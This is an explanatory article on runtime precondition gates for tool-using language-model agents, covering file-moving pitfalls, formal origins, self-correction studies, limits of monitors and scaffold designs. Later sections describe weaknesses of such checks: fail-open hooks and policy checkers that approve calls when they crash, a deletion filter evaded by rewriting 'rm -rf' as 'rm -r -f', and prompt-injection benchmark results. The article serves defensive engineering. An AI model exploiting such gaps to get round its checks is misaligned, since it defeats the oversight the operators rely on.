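# Runtime precondition checks for tool-using language-model agents

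## What a tool call assumes and what a precondition check does

A language-model agent combines a language model with ordinary software that carries out the model's requests. Some of the text the model produces is a tool call, a structured request to run a command, edit a file, change a database record or move a robot. Every tool call assumes something about the environment in which it will run. A command that reads a file works only if the file exists, and a line of code that imports a function works only if the installed library exports it. Such conditions are the call's preconditions. A runtime precondition check tests them against the actual environment just before the call runs, and stops the call if one is false.

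The software around the model, called the scaffold (or "harness" in many papers), works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on a user's own machine. The scaffold builds a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call. If the model returns a tool call, the scaffold executes it, appends the output to the prompt as text and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

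Codex's opening prompt contains little information about the machine, mainly the working directory, the name of the shell and the permissions that apply to commands. The model learns which files exist from the output of its own calls. If it hasn't made a call that would show this, it can rely only on parametric belief, which is what it absorbed in training about how such projects usually look.

A precondition check runs after the model proposes a call and before the scaffold executes it. At that point the scaffold has the exact text of the call and access to the environment, and the call hasn't changed anything yet. Code that allows or rejects calls at this point is called a gate. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) defines a gate as a function that takes the tool's name, its arguments and the current state of the database, and returns "allow" or "reject". The paper's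 gates write nothing and call no model. When a gate rejects a call, the tool never runs, and the agent receives a message giving the reason instead of the tool's result. The loop then continues, and the model can try something else.

### Two commands and a lost file

Suppose an agent is tidying a directory that contains `a.txt` and `b.txt`. It issues `mv a.txt archive` and then `mv b.txt archive`, assuming that `archive` is a directory. The Unix command `mv` can either move or rename a file. The Open Group's *mv*, the command's entry in the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems, specifies that if the last name in the command belongs to an existing directory, `mv` puts the file inside it. Otherwise, `mv` gives the file that name.

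| Command | If `archive` is a directory | If `archive` does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| `mv a.txt archive` | `a.txt` becomes `archive/a.txt` | `a.txt` becomes a file named `archive` |
| `mv b.txt archive` | `b.txt` becomes `archive/b.txt` | `b.txt` replaces that file, and the content of `a.txt` is gone |
| Output and exit status, both times | nothing, 0 | nothing, 0 |

The standard requires `mv` to ask for confirmation before overwriting a file in only two cases: when the command includes the option `-i`, or when the existing file is write-protected and the input comes from a terminal. An ordinary writable file meets neither condition. When `mv` succeeds, it prints nothing and its exit status, the number a command returns when it ends, is zero. So the scaffold appends the same text to the model's prompt in the good case and the bad one. The manual for GNU `mv`, the version most Linux systems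 use, describes the reverse of the agent's problem. Its section *Target directory* explains that a successful `mv` does not guarantee that the file now has the name in the command, since another process may have created a directory of that name in the meantime.

The predicate "`archive` is a directory" is false before the first command. A probe, which is a read-only test of whether a predicate holds now, would detect this. The shell's built-in `test -d archive` is one such probe. A gate that required the predicate would reject the first command while both files were still intact. The predicate "`archive` exists" would be too weak, because if `archive` were an ordinary file, the predicate would be true and the first command would overwrite that file.

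A gate cannot require the destination of every `mv` to be an existing directory, because `mv draft.txt final.txt` is a valid rename. Stopping it would be a false block, the rejection of a call that should have gone through. The command `mv a.txt archive` could be meant to rename the file or to move it into a directory, and the gate can check the command text and the environment but not the model's intent.

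The easiest fix is to write the assumption into the command by adding a trailing slash, as in `mv a.txt archive/`. When the source is not a directory, The Open Group requires `mv` to report an error and move nothing if `archive` is not an existing directory. The agent can then read the error, create the directory and try again, without losing the file. The slash does not help when the source is itself a directory. A mailing-list exchange at GNU (2016) gives a stricter form, `mv one two/.`, which forces an error if `two` does not exist, and the GNU option `-t` also requires a directory. The option `-n`, which GNU's *mv* manual page describes as a ban on overwriting, would have saved the content of `a.txt`, but the first command would still have given the file the wrong name.

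### The set of violated preconditions

Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, a study of coding agents, give this idea a formal definition. Let $s$ be the state immediately before a call. It includes the file tree, the working directory, the installed packages and the names they export, and also the scaffold's own state, such as which file an editor tool has open. Let $a$ be the proposed call and $\phi(a)$ the set of predicates that the call assumes. A probe function $\psi(p, s)$ evaluates predicate $p$ in state $s$. The set of violated preconditions is then

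$$H(a, s) = \{\, p \mid p \in \phi(a),\ \psi(p, s) = \text{false} \,\}.$$

The call passes only if $H(a, s)$ is empty. For `mv a.txt archive`, read as a move into a directory, $\phi(a)$ contains "`a.txt` exists" and "`archive` is a directory". Only the first is true, so $H(a, s)$ contains just the second, which is also the explanation the agent needs. If the agent had run `mkdir archive` first, the set would have been empty. Shan and colleagues describe any call with a non-empty set as a "hallucinated tool call". The label applies whether the model invented a file or misremembered a real file's location.

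Their examples show how much a short call can assume. The Python line `from dvc import DVC` carries two predicates: that a package `dvc` is importable, and that it defines or re-exports the name `DVC`. In their case the package is importable but lacks that name, so a check on the package alone would let the call through. In another example, an agent issues `search_file "ClassDef" 100 1200` to search lines 100 to 1200. The tool takes its second argument as a file name, so the call assumes that a file called `100` exists. The predicates also depend on the operation. Reading a file requires that the file exist, whereas creating one generally requires only that its parent directory exist.

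The definition of $\phi(a)$ includes everything the call assumes, but an implemented gate checks only the assumptions its code can extract from the call. It may therefore find no violation even though an assumption it didn't extract is false. A call can also be a mistake when all its preconditions hold, as when an agent deletes the wrong file.

### Origins in program proofs and planning

The vocabulary is much older than language models. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) introduced the notation $P\{Q\}R$, which means that if the assertion $P$ is true before program $Q$ starts, then $R$ will be true when $Q$ completes. $P$ is the precondition and $R$ is the postcondition, the condition that should hold after a successful step. Hoare credited the underlying treatment to Floyd. Hoare also gave a rule for sequences. If $P\{Q_1\}R_1$ and $R_1\{Q_2\}R$ both hold, then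 $P\{Q_1; Q_2\}R$ holds, so the first step has to establish the precondition of the second.

In the `mv` example, such a chain breaks at the start. A Hoare triple gives no guarantee about a run in which $P$ is false, which is the situation of an agent whose assumption is wrong. Hoare wanted to prove properties of a program from its text before anyone ran it. An agent writes its program one call at a time and sees each result before it writes the next, so there is no complete text to prove anything about, and the precondition must be tested at run time.

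Run-time tests of this kind came with design by contract, which *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) presents as a way to make object-oriented software more reliable. A contract lists what the caller of a routine must ensure and what the routine delivers in return. Eiffel Software, the company behind Meyer's programming language Eiffel, gives the example of an airline passenger who must reach the airport five minutes before departure, with acceptable baggage and a paid fare, and in return gets to Chicago. In Eiffel, the programmer writes the precondition into the code, so a routine that sets the seconds of a clock can include the clause `0 <= s and s <= 59`. Eiffel Software's *Design by Contract and Assertions* explains that the routine's body never executes if a call violates the clause. The caller is still responsible for meeting the precondition, so Eiffel Software advises programmers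 never to test for it inside the routine's body. When the caller is a language model, a gate outside the tool performs the run-time check.

Planning research contributed preconditions for physical actions. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) presented a program that plans a robot's actions, and *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) described how the robot used such plans. Each action has a precondition, a list of facts to delete from the planner's model of the world and a list of facts to add. To go through door $d$ from room $r_1$ to room $r_2$, the robot must be in $r_1$ and $d$ must connect the two rooms. Afterwards the planner replaces the robot's old location in the model with the new one. The planner tests preconditions against this model, which can be wrong, so Fikes and colleagues paired the planner with a second program, PLANEX, that supervised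 execution. At every step PLANEX had to determine whether the plan had produced the expected results so far and, in a close precursor of the gate, whether the rest of the plan could run in the current state of the world.

Planning researchers later agreed on a common notation. *PDDL* (1998), the manual of the Planning Domain Definition Language, specified one for a planning competition that year. In it, as *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* lays out, every action can have a field for its precondition and a field for its effect. Moving a file into a directory would look roughly like this:

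```
(:action move-into
  :parameters (?file ?dir)
  :precondition (and (is-file ?file) (is-directory ?dir))
  :effect (in ?file ?dir))
```

A rename would be a separate action with its own precondition. `mv` is a problem because it combines moving and renaming in one command, and the state of the disk determines which one happens.

### What can happen to a call

In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) sorts the outcomes of a call by comparing its actual effect with the intended one. In a success, the two match. In a clean failure, the call is refused or does nothing, and the agent learns of this and can recover. In a silent failure, the call takes effect in the wrong way and returns no error, so nothing prompts the agent to recover. A command with a flag that the installed version does not support usually fails cleanly. If someone has inserted a line near the top of a file since the agent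 last read it, an instruction to replace lines 40 to 52 fails silently, because the edit overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. If the instruction instead quotes the text to be replaced, an outdated quotation finds no match and the edit fails cleanly. Like the slash after `archive`, the quotation puts the assumption inside the call, where ordinary software can test it.

Some outcomes fall between these classes. GNU's `mv` can move the first of three directories to another disk and then fail on the second, leaving an error message and a partly completed move. With the option `-u`, it skips a file if the existing copy at the destination is as new or newer, and reports no failure. An agent that takes the zero exit status as proof of a move is then mistaken, just as it would be after a silent failure, although no data has been lost.

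Althoubi argues for checking before the action because later checks miss silent failures. A test passes if it does not cover the damaged part of the file, and a human reviewer cannot read everything that a fast agent does. This argument is a little too strong, since a simple postcondition, "`archive/a.txt` exists", would have exposed the first `mv` immediately, and another rename would have repaired it. After the second `mv`, the same test would still reveal the error, but the content of `a.txt` could not be recovered. The better reason to check first is that some effects are hard or impossible to undo.

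### Permissive tools, facts and policies

Whether a false precondition leads to a clean or a silent failure depends largely on the tool. Reddy and colleagues study simulated customer service, where an agent changes records in a company's database. In their airline setting, the cancellation tool is permissive, meaning that it executes any well-formed call. It may check that the reservation exists and then cancel it, even if the airline's rules forbid the cancellation. In their retail setting, the cancellation tool is self-enforcing. It checks that the order is still pending and that the reason is valid, and if either check fails, it returns an error and changes nothing.

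Most tools enforce some preconditions and not others, so it makes more sense to apply "self-enforcing" and "permissive" to each precondition than to the whole tool. The airline tool is self-enforcing about whether the reservation exists and permissive about the airline's rules. Plain `mv` returns an error if `a.txt` is missing but not if `archive` is missing.

Reddy and colleagues point out that when a tool already enforces a precondition, a correct gate only duplicates the tool's own check. The gate can still save the agent a failed step and the work of reading an error message, and most of the mismatches that Shan and colleagues study are ones the tool itself would catch. When the tool does not enforce the precondition, the gate prevents a wrong change that nothing else would have reported. Evidence that gates save failed steps is therefore not evidence that they prevent unreported wrong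 changes, or vice versa.

The airline example also brings in a different kind of precondition. "`archive` is a directory" is a factual precondition: it concerns how things stand, and if it is false the call cannot have its intended effect. "The rules allow cancellation of this fare" is a policy precondition. The database can record a forbidden cancellation exactly as easily as a permitted one, and the call does precisely what the agent wanted. Only a rule that somebody wrote down makes it wrong. Both kinds occur with both kinds of tool:

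| | Self-enforcing tool | Permissive tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Factual precondition** | Running a script that does not exist returns an error | `mv a.txt archive` renames the file when the directory is missing |
| **Policy precondition** | The retail tool refuses to cancel an order that is no longer pending | The airline tool cancels a booking that the rules protect |

A programmer can often work out factual preconditions from a tool's documentation, as with the slash and the `-t` option of `mv`. For policy preconditions, somebody has to translate a document written for people into code. Reddy and colleagues' cancellation gate encodes the airline's rules on fare, timing, insurance and flights already flown, which it can check because the database holds the relevant facts. They restrict their claims to what they call "state-decidable" rules, which a program can settle from the current state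 and the arguments of the call. A gate cannot check a rule that depends on the customer's reason for cancelling if no record contains that reason.

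## The argument for placing the check outside the model

An agent can query the airline's database as easily as a gate can, and a coding agent can always run `ls`. The argument for putting the check in the scaffold anyway rests partly on where false assumptions come from, because some leave evidence in the prompt that the model could use and others leave none.

### How an assumption comes to be false

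Training is the most familiar source of these errors. In examples from Shan and colleagues, one call imports `textual.src` in a repository where the path is `src/textual`, and another imports `env` from a module that exports only `Env`. Both names are plausible but slightly wrong. Changes between library versions cause similar errors. The line `from collections import Mapping` worked for years, until Python 3.10 removed the name. Plenty of old code still contains it, so a model trained on that code may keep writing it.

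Other assumptions concern things that no training data could contain. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate everyday apps for a user. In one case, the user asks for the items on an emailed checklist, and the agent orders everything in the shopping cart without reading it, although the cart also holds three unrelated items from earlier browsing. In another, an agent has to delete a payment card across several apps, but it deletes the card in one and assumes that no other app stores it.

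The agent's own calls can also make a true assumption false. If it adds an import at the top of a file, for instance, the line numbers it read earlier are out of date. A call that went wrong without an error does the same. After the first `mv` in the earlier example, nothing in the prompt shows that `archive` is now a file, so the agent goes on as if `archive/a.txt` existed. (Other people and programs change the environment too, which is a problem for gates as well as models.)

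In a long task, the scaffold may cut or summarise old tool results to keep the prompt within the model's limit. Suppose the agent read early on that a project keeps its settings in `conf/prod.yaml`, but the summary contains only "read the settings". The agent then has to guess the path. An agent can also fail to use information that is still in the prompt. Jiang and colleagues examined 30 failed runs on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, and in 10 of them the main error was an action that contradicted something the agent had already retrieved. They suspect that distance within the prompt and cluttered output caused these errors.

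Finally, a user can say something untrue. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) gives the example of a refund that requires the company to have received the returned item, when the order record is marked "not shipped". If a customer insists that the parcel is already back, that claim becomes part of the prompt, but it is not evidence that the parcel arrived.

### The argument in steps

The case for a gate runs roughly as follows:

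1. The model that made the assumption also judges it, so whatever misled the model once can mislead it again.
2. Without a new observation, further reasoning adds no information about the environment.
3. An instruction to verify first produces that observation only some of the time.
4. Code at the point of execution runs on every call.

Althoubi largely assumes that a model cannot reliably catch its own mistakes by introspection. Other researchers have tested versions of that claim, and the results are more mixed than the argument suggests.

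### Thinking again without looking

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a mostly theoretical paper on runtime checks for agents, gives a formal version of the claim about information. It considers rules that use some information $I$ to decide whether to block a call. Such a rule can miss a violation or block a valid call. For each tolerated miss rate $\beta$, let $\mathrm{roc}_I(\beta)$ be the lowest false-block rate that any rule using $I$ can reach. Ray shows that, for a single decision, no rule, ensemble or wrapper with the same $I$ can beat this curve. Adding information can lower the curve and never raises it. This is close to true by definition, but it helps show that extra reasoning over the same information cannot improve on the curve.

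If the prompt in the `mv` example is the same whether or not `archive` is a directory, a rule that uses only the prompt must block with the same probability $q$ in both cases. It then misses a bad call with probability $1-q$ and blocks a good one with probability $q$, so $\mathrm{roc}_I(\beta) = 1-\beta$. To miss only 5% of the bad calls, it has to block 95% of the good ones. If $I$ also includes the result of `test -d archive`, both error rates can be zero.

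The theorem limits what a model can achieve with the best possible use of its prompt, though, and its first answer may fall well short of that limit. An agent that overlooked a fact from forty steps earlier could correct itself by rereading. So reasoning alone can help when the evidence is already in the prompt, even though it reveals nothing new about the environment.

Research on self-correction, in which a model revises its own answer without tools or outside feedback, fits this picture fairly well. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) recount that Huang and colleagues (2023) found that models often failed to improve on reasoning tasks, and that Kamoi and colleagues (2024) attributed overstated gains to impractical set-ups and unfair evaluations. Stav and colleagues' own tests of five models were more favourable, with the largest gains on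 SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 75.6% to 93.6% correct after a second pass, and across the five models revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average.

A SAT formula contains everything needed to check a proposed solution, but a prompt usually doesn't contain enough to check whether a file exists. Stav and colleagues also found some smaller gains on expert-knowledge questions, so a second pass might improve a model's guess about which names a library usually exports. The model still can't determine from a second pass which version is installed on the machine.

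Revision also breaks correct answers. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, ran 29 open-weight models on three benchmarks. A second pass lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings on BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions), 10 of 28 on GSM8K (school mathematics) and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause (causal inference). Reasoning models were not immune. Phi-4-reasoning-plus fixed 27 answers on GSM8K and spoiled 31, although a token limit cut many of its reasoning traces short. Zhang writes the change in accuracy as

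$$\Delta = (1-\mathrm{Acc}_0)\cdot\mathrm{Recovery} - \mathrm{Acc}_0\cdot\mathrm{Harm},$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}_0$ is the initial accuracy, Recovery the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and Harm the share of right answers that it spoils. This matters for tool calls if most of them are valid to begin with. Suppose 95% are valid, and a second pass repairs 35% of the bad calls and spoils 2% of the good ones. Then $\Delta = 0.05 \times 0.35 - 0.95 \times 0.02 = -0.0015$, and the agent has paid for an extra model call at every step to end up slightly worse off.

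None of those benchmarks involves acting on an environment, but Jiang and colleagues ran a comparison on benchmarks that do. They adapted Self-Refine, in which a model critiques and rewrites its own output, so that GPT-5-mini reconsidered each action that would change the environment. Success fell from 63.7% to 60.1% on AppWorld's normal tasks and from 42.0% to 40.1% on its harder ones. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, it fell from 70.6% to 62.4%. The critiques often relied on false assumptions, which led the model to reject actions. This is good evidence that a model can repeat its error when it judges its own actions, although it comes from one model and one prompting method.

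### The agent can run `ls`

An agent can use its tools to check whether `archive` is a directory, which gives it the same observation a gate would have. So "the model cannot verify" can only mean that the model cannot verify by introspection and does not reliably run the check.

In Jiang and colleagues' tests, 70% of GPT-5-mini's calls on normal tasks and 88% on harder ones were reads, even without any added instruction or check. The problem seems to be that the agent reads many things but misses the one its next action depends on.

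Telling an agent to inspect its environment helps a lot. Jiang and colleagues compared two instructions, one to inspect content instead of guessing and one to explore the environment at the start. Their full system, ACCORD, adds a second model-based agent that examines every proposed write (an action that changes the environment) and can make read-only calls before it approves or rejects the write.

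| GPT-5-mini on AppWorld | Normal tasks completed | Harder tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 63.7% | 42.0% |
| "Inspect, don't guess" | 69.6% | 54.2% |
| "Explore first" | 61.9% | not reported |
| Both instructions | 72.0% | 60.4% |
| Both, plus a check before each write | 78.0% | 62.6% |

On the harder tasks, the two instructions account for 18.4 of the 20.6 points gained, so prompting does help here. The remaining 2.2 points are consistent with the agent following the instructions only some of the time. But these figures are success rates, which don't show how often the agent complied, and the second agent may help for other reasons. Exploring at the start did not help by itself, probably because the agent did not yet know which facts its later actions would need.

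*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) uses a small model to suggest why an agent might skip even an easy check. The agent can act on a remembered premise, stop, or verify the premise first. Let $p$ be the probability that the premise is false, $\theta$ the loss from acting on a false premise, $\kappa$ the loss from stopping, and $c$ the loss from verifying. Without verification, the agent's lowest expected loss is $\min(\theta p, \kappa)$. If verification is perfect and $\theta > \kappa$, verifying has an expected loss of $c + p\kappa$, because the agent then stops only if the premise is false.

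With $c = 0.01$, $\kappa = 1$, $\theta = 10$ and $p = 0.05$, the expected loss is 0.5 for acting and 0.06 for verifying, so the agent should verify. But an agent that puts $p$ at 0.001 calculates 0.01 for acting and 0.011 for verifying, so it acts. The decision to verify therefore depends on the agent's confidence, whose accuracy is in doubt. Jiang and colleagues similarly describe failed runs in which a confident agent treated verifying as optional, even when its confidence had no basis in the current environment.

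*Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Heo et al., 2026) makes the best case for letting the model do the check itself. Its procedure, BLACKSWAN, holds back every action that would change something. The model first predicts what the action should achieve and lists specific ways it could be wrong, then looks for evidence using read-only calls. If the evidence confirms one of the suspicions, the model must draft a replacement action. On AppWorld's harder tasks, this raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate from 58.4% to 84.7% with thinking mode on, and from 48.0% to 81.5% with it off.

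These figures also suggest that reasoning models don't reliably check their assumptions unprompted. Thinking alone added about 10 points, while the procedure added more than 33 points without thinking and 26 with it. If thinking reliably led the model to test its assumptions, the procedure should have added much less when thinking was on. This inference is indirect, again drawn from success rates, and the gap may narrow with stronger models, since GLM-5.3-Flash started at 77.5% and rose only to 83.5%.

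Success depended on when the model formed its suspicions. When it wrote them down before looking, its success rate without thinking was 81.6%. When it formed them while looking, the rate was 72.7%, about the same as the 72.6% for a version that only tried to confirm the action's requirements. Oh and colleagues also rebuilt ACCORD from its published description and found that its benefit depended on the model. With Qwen3-4B, it completed 14.9% of normal tasks, compared with 23.2% with no check. BLACKSWAN did better than no check with all four models, but with three of them it cost 1.5 to 9.4 times as much as the unchecked agent.

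In both systems, the model verifies well when ordinary code makes it do so. ACCORD's scaffold, for example, sorts AppWorld's calls by HTTP method, so any `POST`, `PUT` or `DELETE` triggers the check regardless of the model's confidence. These experiments therefore support putting the trigger outside the model, but they don't settle whether code or a model should then judge whether the precondition holds. Code is faster and exact for checking that "`archive` is a directory", but it is hard to see what code could check that "these are the people who came to dinner".

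The claim that code runs every time holds only for calls that pass through the gate, and Althoubi explicitly assumes an executor that does not bypass the check. A command such as `python fix.py` may look harmless while the script behind it changes dozens of files, so Shan and colleagues' checker reads the script's source. A check that runs every time can still miss errors. For example, their checker lets a call through when a probe is inconclusive.

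### What a monitor can enforce

Theory also limits which rules a gate can enforce, however good its code. Ray builds on a result he credits to Schneider (2000), that a monitor watching a program run can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule that, if broken, is broken at a definite point and cannot be repaired afterwards. Ray requires that a gate never let a violation through and never alter a sequence of calls that obeys the rule. He proves that a gate can meet both requirements exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate's memory is rich enough to recognise which sequences are still acceptable. The proof assumes that every query the gate makes returns an exact answer.

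A gate outside the model can enforce a daily cap on transfers to one recipient by keeping a running total. It can also block emails after the user revokes access. Factual preconditions can be enforced the same way. An agent can break the rule "never move a file into `archive` unless `archive` is a directory" only when it makes the call, so the gate can run `test -d archive` just before allowing the move. The result is reliable as long as nothing else changes the disk between the check and the move.

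Ray's counterexample is the rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. The agent never breaks this rule at any definite point, because the confirmation could always come later. If the gate allows the payment and no confirmation follows, it can't take the money back. If it blocks the payment, it may have stopped an agent that was about to confirm. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) studied a stronger kind of monitor that could hold the payment back and release it together with the confirmation. Ray's gate can't do this because it has to decide before each irreversible call.

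Deciding whether to allow one call can be easy even when analysing the whole set of rules is not. Ray shows that no program can determine in general whether a set of rules could ever block anything if the rules may use two counters that go down as well as up. A program can determine this for simpler rules, including caps that only count upwards.

The guarantee becomes probabilistic when the gate has to rely on a fallible judge. Deciding whether an email contains personal information requires interpretation, and Barke and Murali note that language models have made such predicates easy to evaluate but hard to trust. The designer must trade missed violations against false blocks, and even with a small miss rate, the chance of missing at least one violation grows over a long task. If each of $H$ calls independently has probability $q$ of being a violation, and the judge misses a share $\beta$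 of violations, then at least one gets through with probability $1-(1-q\beta)^H$. With $q$ and $\beta$ both at 5%, this probability is about 22% over 100 calls.

Ray's experiments suggest that calibrating a model judge to catch most violations can make it block many harmless instructions too. He tested 23 model judges on 132 instructions from a security benchmark, without the context a deployed judge would have. When he calibrated the judges to miss at most 5% of violations, all of them blocked every instruction. At a 10% target, one of the better judges, Gemma-2-9B, still blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

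Blocking also changes what the agent does next. When the same attacks were run against an agent with and without one of the gates, 34 succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. Error rates logged without a gate therefore may not reliably predict how the same agent will behave with one.

### Executable is not the same as right

Even an exact predicate tests only the condition someone wrote down. Althoubi's checker, for example, can establish whether a command can run as written, but not whether running it is a good idea.

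Oh and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the attendees. The agent confirms the bill amount and reads the guest list on the invitation, and both checks pass. But one guest had cancelled by message, so the split is wrong. A gate could have caught this only if someone had thought to make "has not cancelled" a precondition and specified where the gate should look.

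A gate also has nothing to examine when the agent never proposes a required call. In Oh and colleagues' tests, this omission was the most frequent error for every agent. The best place to catch it is the call that ends the task, because "do not finish while a payment lacks its confirmation" is a safety property, unlike "confirm every payment eventually". BLACKSWAN rejected that final call in 20.7% of failed tasks and 2.9% of successful ones.

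## How agent scaffolds check a call before running it

Scaffolds that check calls mostly follow the same steps, whatever kind of tool they guard. In pseudocode:

```
function check(call, env):
    action   = normalise(call)
    violated = []
    unknown  = []
    for p in preconditions(action):
        result = probe(p, env)          # read-only; a crash counts as UNKNOWN
        if result == FALSE:   violated.append(p)
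        if result == UNKNOWN: unknown.append(p)
    if violated:                          return REJECT(violated)
    if unknown and fails_closed(action):  return REJECT(unknown)
    if unknown:                           return WARN(unknown)
    return ALLOW
```

After intercepting the call, the scaffold first normalises it (rewrites it in a standard form). The command `cd docs && cat intro.md` becomes a change of directory followed by a read of `docs/intro.md`, because the second part runs in the new directory. Without this step, the check compares the text of commands rather than what they do. For example, a sample script in the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, blocks deletion commands that contain the text `rm -rf`, but it doesn't block `rm -r -f`, which deletes the same files.

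The list of preconditions has to account for what earlier parts of a command do. In `mkdir archive && mv a.txt archive/`, the directory doesn't exist when the gate runs its checks, but it will exist by the time `mv` starts. A gate that tested every precondition against the current state of the disk would block this correct command.

Some preconditions depend on what happened earlier in the task, so a gate may also need to keep a record. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a gate that records the agent's calls and keeps counters. One of its example rules requires an approval before any refund and caps the refund at $42. If the agent proposes a $50 refund, ContrAgent rejects the call before it runs, even if an approval is on record. It also removes the rejected call from its record so that the refund doesn't count towards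 a later limit.

A rejection should give the agent enough information to recover. ContrAgent returns the rule's identifier, a short explanation and any required next step, such as "call check_policy first". Depending on the rule, it can instead redirect the call to a safer alternative or pass the decision to a person. In Barke and Murali's refund example, the message shows the required return status, "received", next to the actual one, "not_shipped", and the agent then asks for confirmation of the return. Agents don't always recover this well. In Xiao and colleagues' simulated healthcare tasks, the success rate on permitted requests fell from 90% to 83% with the gate because the agent didn't retry, although it had received the message and was free to do so.

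Checks in code can be fast. ContrAgent added 0.16 milliseconds per call in one test, compared with 50 to 500 milliseconds for defences that ran a classifier or a second language model. But ContrAgent reads only the calls, their results and its own counters, and a probe that queries a remote database would take longer.

### When a probe gives no answer

A probe can time out, crash or return something the gate can't interpret. A fail-open gate then allows the call, and a fail-closed gate rejects it. Suppose that when a probe gives no answer, the precondition is false with probability $r$. Let $L$ be the loss if a bad call runs and $B$ the loss from blocking a good one. Failing closed is better when

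$$rL > (1-r)B.$$

With $r = 0.1$, that means $L$ must be more than nine times $B$. Trying to read a missing file wastes one step and returns an error message, so the gate should let the call through. A payment to the wrong account easily passes the threshold. The choice therefore depends on the tool as well as the probe, and failing open does little harm when the tool enforces the same precondition.

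When the checker that Shan and colleagues built for coding agents can't determine whether a precondition holds, it allows the call and records the uncertainty with the rest of its evidence. This suits their setting because the tool itself would catch most of the errors anyway.

In other systems, failing open seems to be a by-product of error handling. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. An optional component has a model check each call against a security policy and decide whether to approve it, refuse it or ask the user. If the reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request fails, the code treats the call as approved. Five of the six return paths in the checking function allow the call. Two later guards would block the call if the component raised an error, but they never act because the component turns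 every error into an approval.

Coding agents that let users add their own checks are often designed to fail open, meaning that a tool call still runs if its check breaks. In Command Code, a user can register a hook, a script that the agent runs at a fixed point, such as just before a tool call. Command Code's *Hooks Reference* specifies that exit code 2 skips the tool, while any other error code lets it run. If the script prints invalid JSON, the agent logs a warning and proceeds. Notes by jaan.to describe the same rule for exit codes in Claude Code. Most scripts that crash exit with a code other than 2, so under this rule the tool call usually runs when a check crashes.

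### Where the preconditions come from

The simplest method is for a programmer to write each tool's preconditions by hand, as Reddy and colleagues did for the airline's cancellation rules. Handwritten preconditions can cover policy as well as fact, but someone has to write them for every tool and redo them when the tool or the policy changes.

Hand-written lists are a poor fit for a shell because it accepts an unlimited variety of commands. Shan and colleagues instead derive the predicates from the text of the call. Their checker extracts paths from shell commands, Python file operations and editor actions, then picks predicates to suit the operation. A new task requires no preparation. But the text of a call contains no company policy, so this method finds only factual preconditions.

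A language model can translate documentation into both kinds. Xiao and colleagues have a model turn each sentence of a policy into a logical formula with blanks, which ordinary code then fills from a fixed list of predicates, such as "tool $T$ is invoked" or "the caller holds permission $Q$". Because the formula could be subtly wrong, the system translates it back into plain language for a person to review, and a solver checks for rules that contradict each other. The system then enforces the rules without a model. But the fixed list limits what the rules can express. For one customer-service benchmark, the researchers encoded 37 rules that depend only on tool names, arguments and the order of calls, and left out every rule that needs a fact from the company's database.

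*HERA* (2026), which studies when agents should decline to act, uses documentation to build simulated environments. One agent extracts the rules and separates them from invented records and assumptions. A coding agent then writes the tools, and each tool that changes state must implement its declared preconditions. Automated tests try valid and invalid inputs and check whether failed calls leave partial updates. The check for partial updates is worth copying, because a tool can return an error after it has already changed part of a record.

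Rules can also come from past trajectories. Xiao and colleagues tried this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's output. Rules written without knowledge of the attacks reduced the attackers' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3% across 22 models. Rules mined from recordings of the attacks reduced it to 1.7%, but Xiao and colleagues scored these rules on the same attacks, so the 1.7% measures only how well they fit known failures.

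Finally, the acting model can propose the preconditions itself. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), a model writes a program of prioritised rules and declares what each rule assumes about the environment, with a check for each assumption. Ordinary code runs these checks at every step. It treats an assumption as broken once observations have contradicted it at least three times in an episode and more often than they have confirmed it. The rules that rely on it then stop applying and lower-priority rules take over. The checks still raised false alarms in 21% of episodes of the video game Seaquest in which nothing had changed. Missed violations are harder to count, since a model declares only the assumptions it has noticed.

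### Inside the tool, in front of it, or by hiding the tool

A check inside the tool protects every caller, including a script that doesn't go through the agent's gate, and can run immediately before the action. A separate gate is better when nobody on the project can change the tool, or when the precondition depends on the agent's earlier calls, which the tool can't access.

The third option is to keep a tool's full definition out of the model's prompt until the tool's preconditions hold. Sadani and Kumar (2026) propose this in *Tool Attention Is All You Need* for agents connected to many tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and outside services. Each tool carries preconditions such as "requires authentication" or "only after a search". Before each turn, the scaffold selects the tools whose preconditions hold and whose descriptions resemble the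 user's request, and gives the model full definitions of the best matches. The other tools appear only as one-line summaries. If the model calls one of those, the scaffold rejects the call with an error.

Hiding a tool can enforce only preconditions that don't depend on the call's arguments. The scaffold can check whether a user has logged in before the model writes the call, but it can't check whether `archive` is a directory until the model has named `archive`. The agent may also learn less from hiding than from a gate's rejection, because "tool not available" doesn't include what would make the tool available. In Sadani and Kumar's design, a low similarity score can hide a tool that the agent needs. They argue that rejecting calls to hidden tools makes aggressive filtering safe, but the agent still lacks the tool after the rejection.

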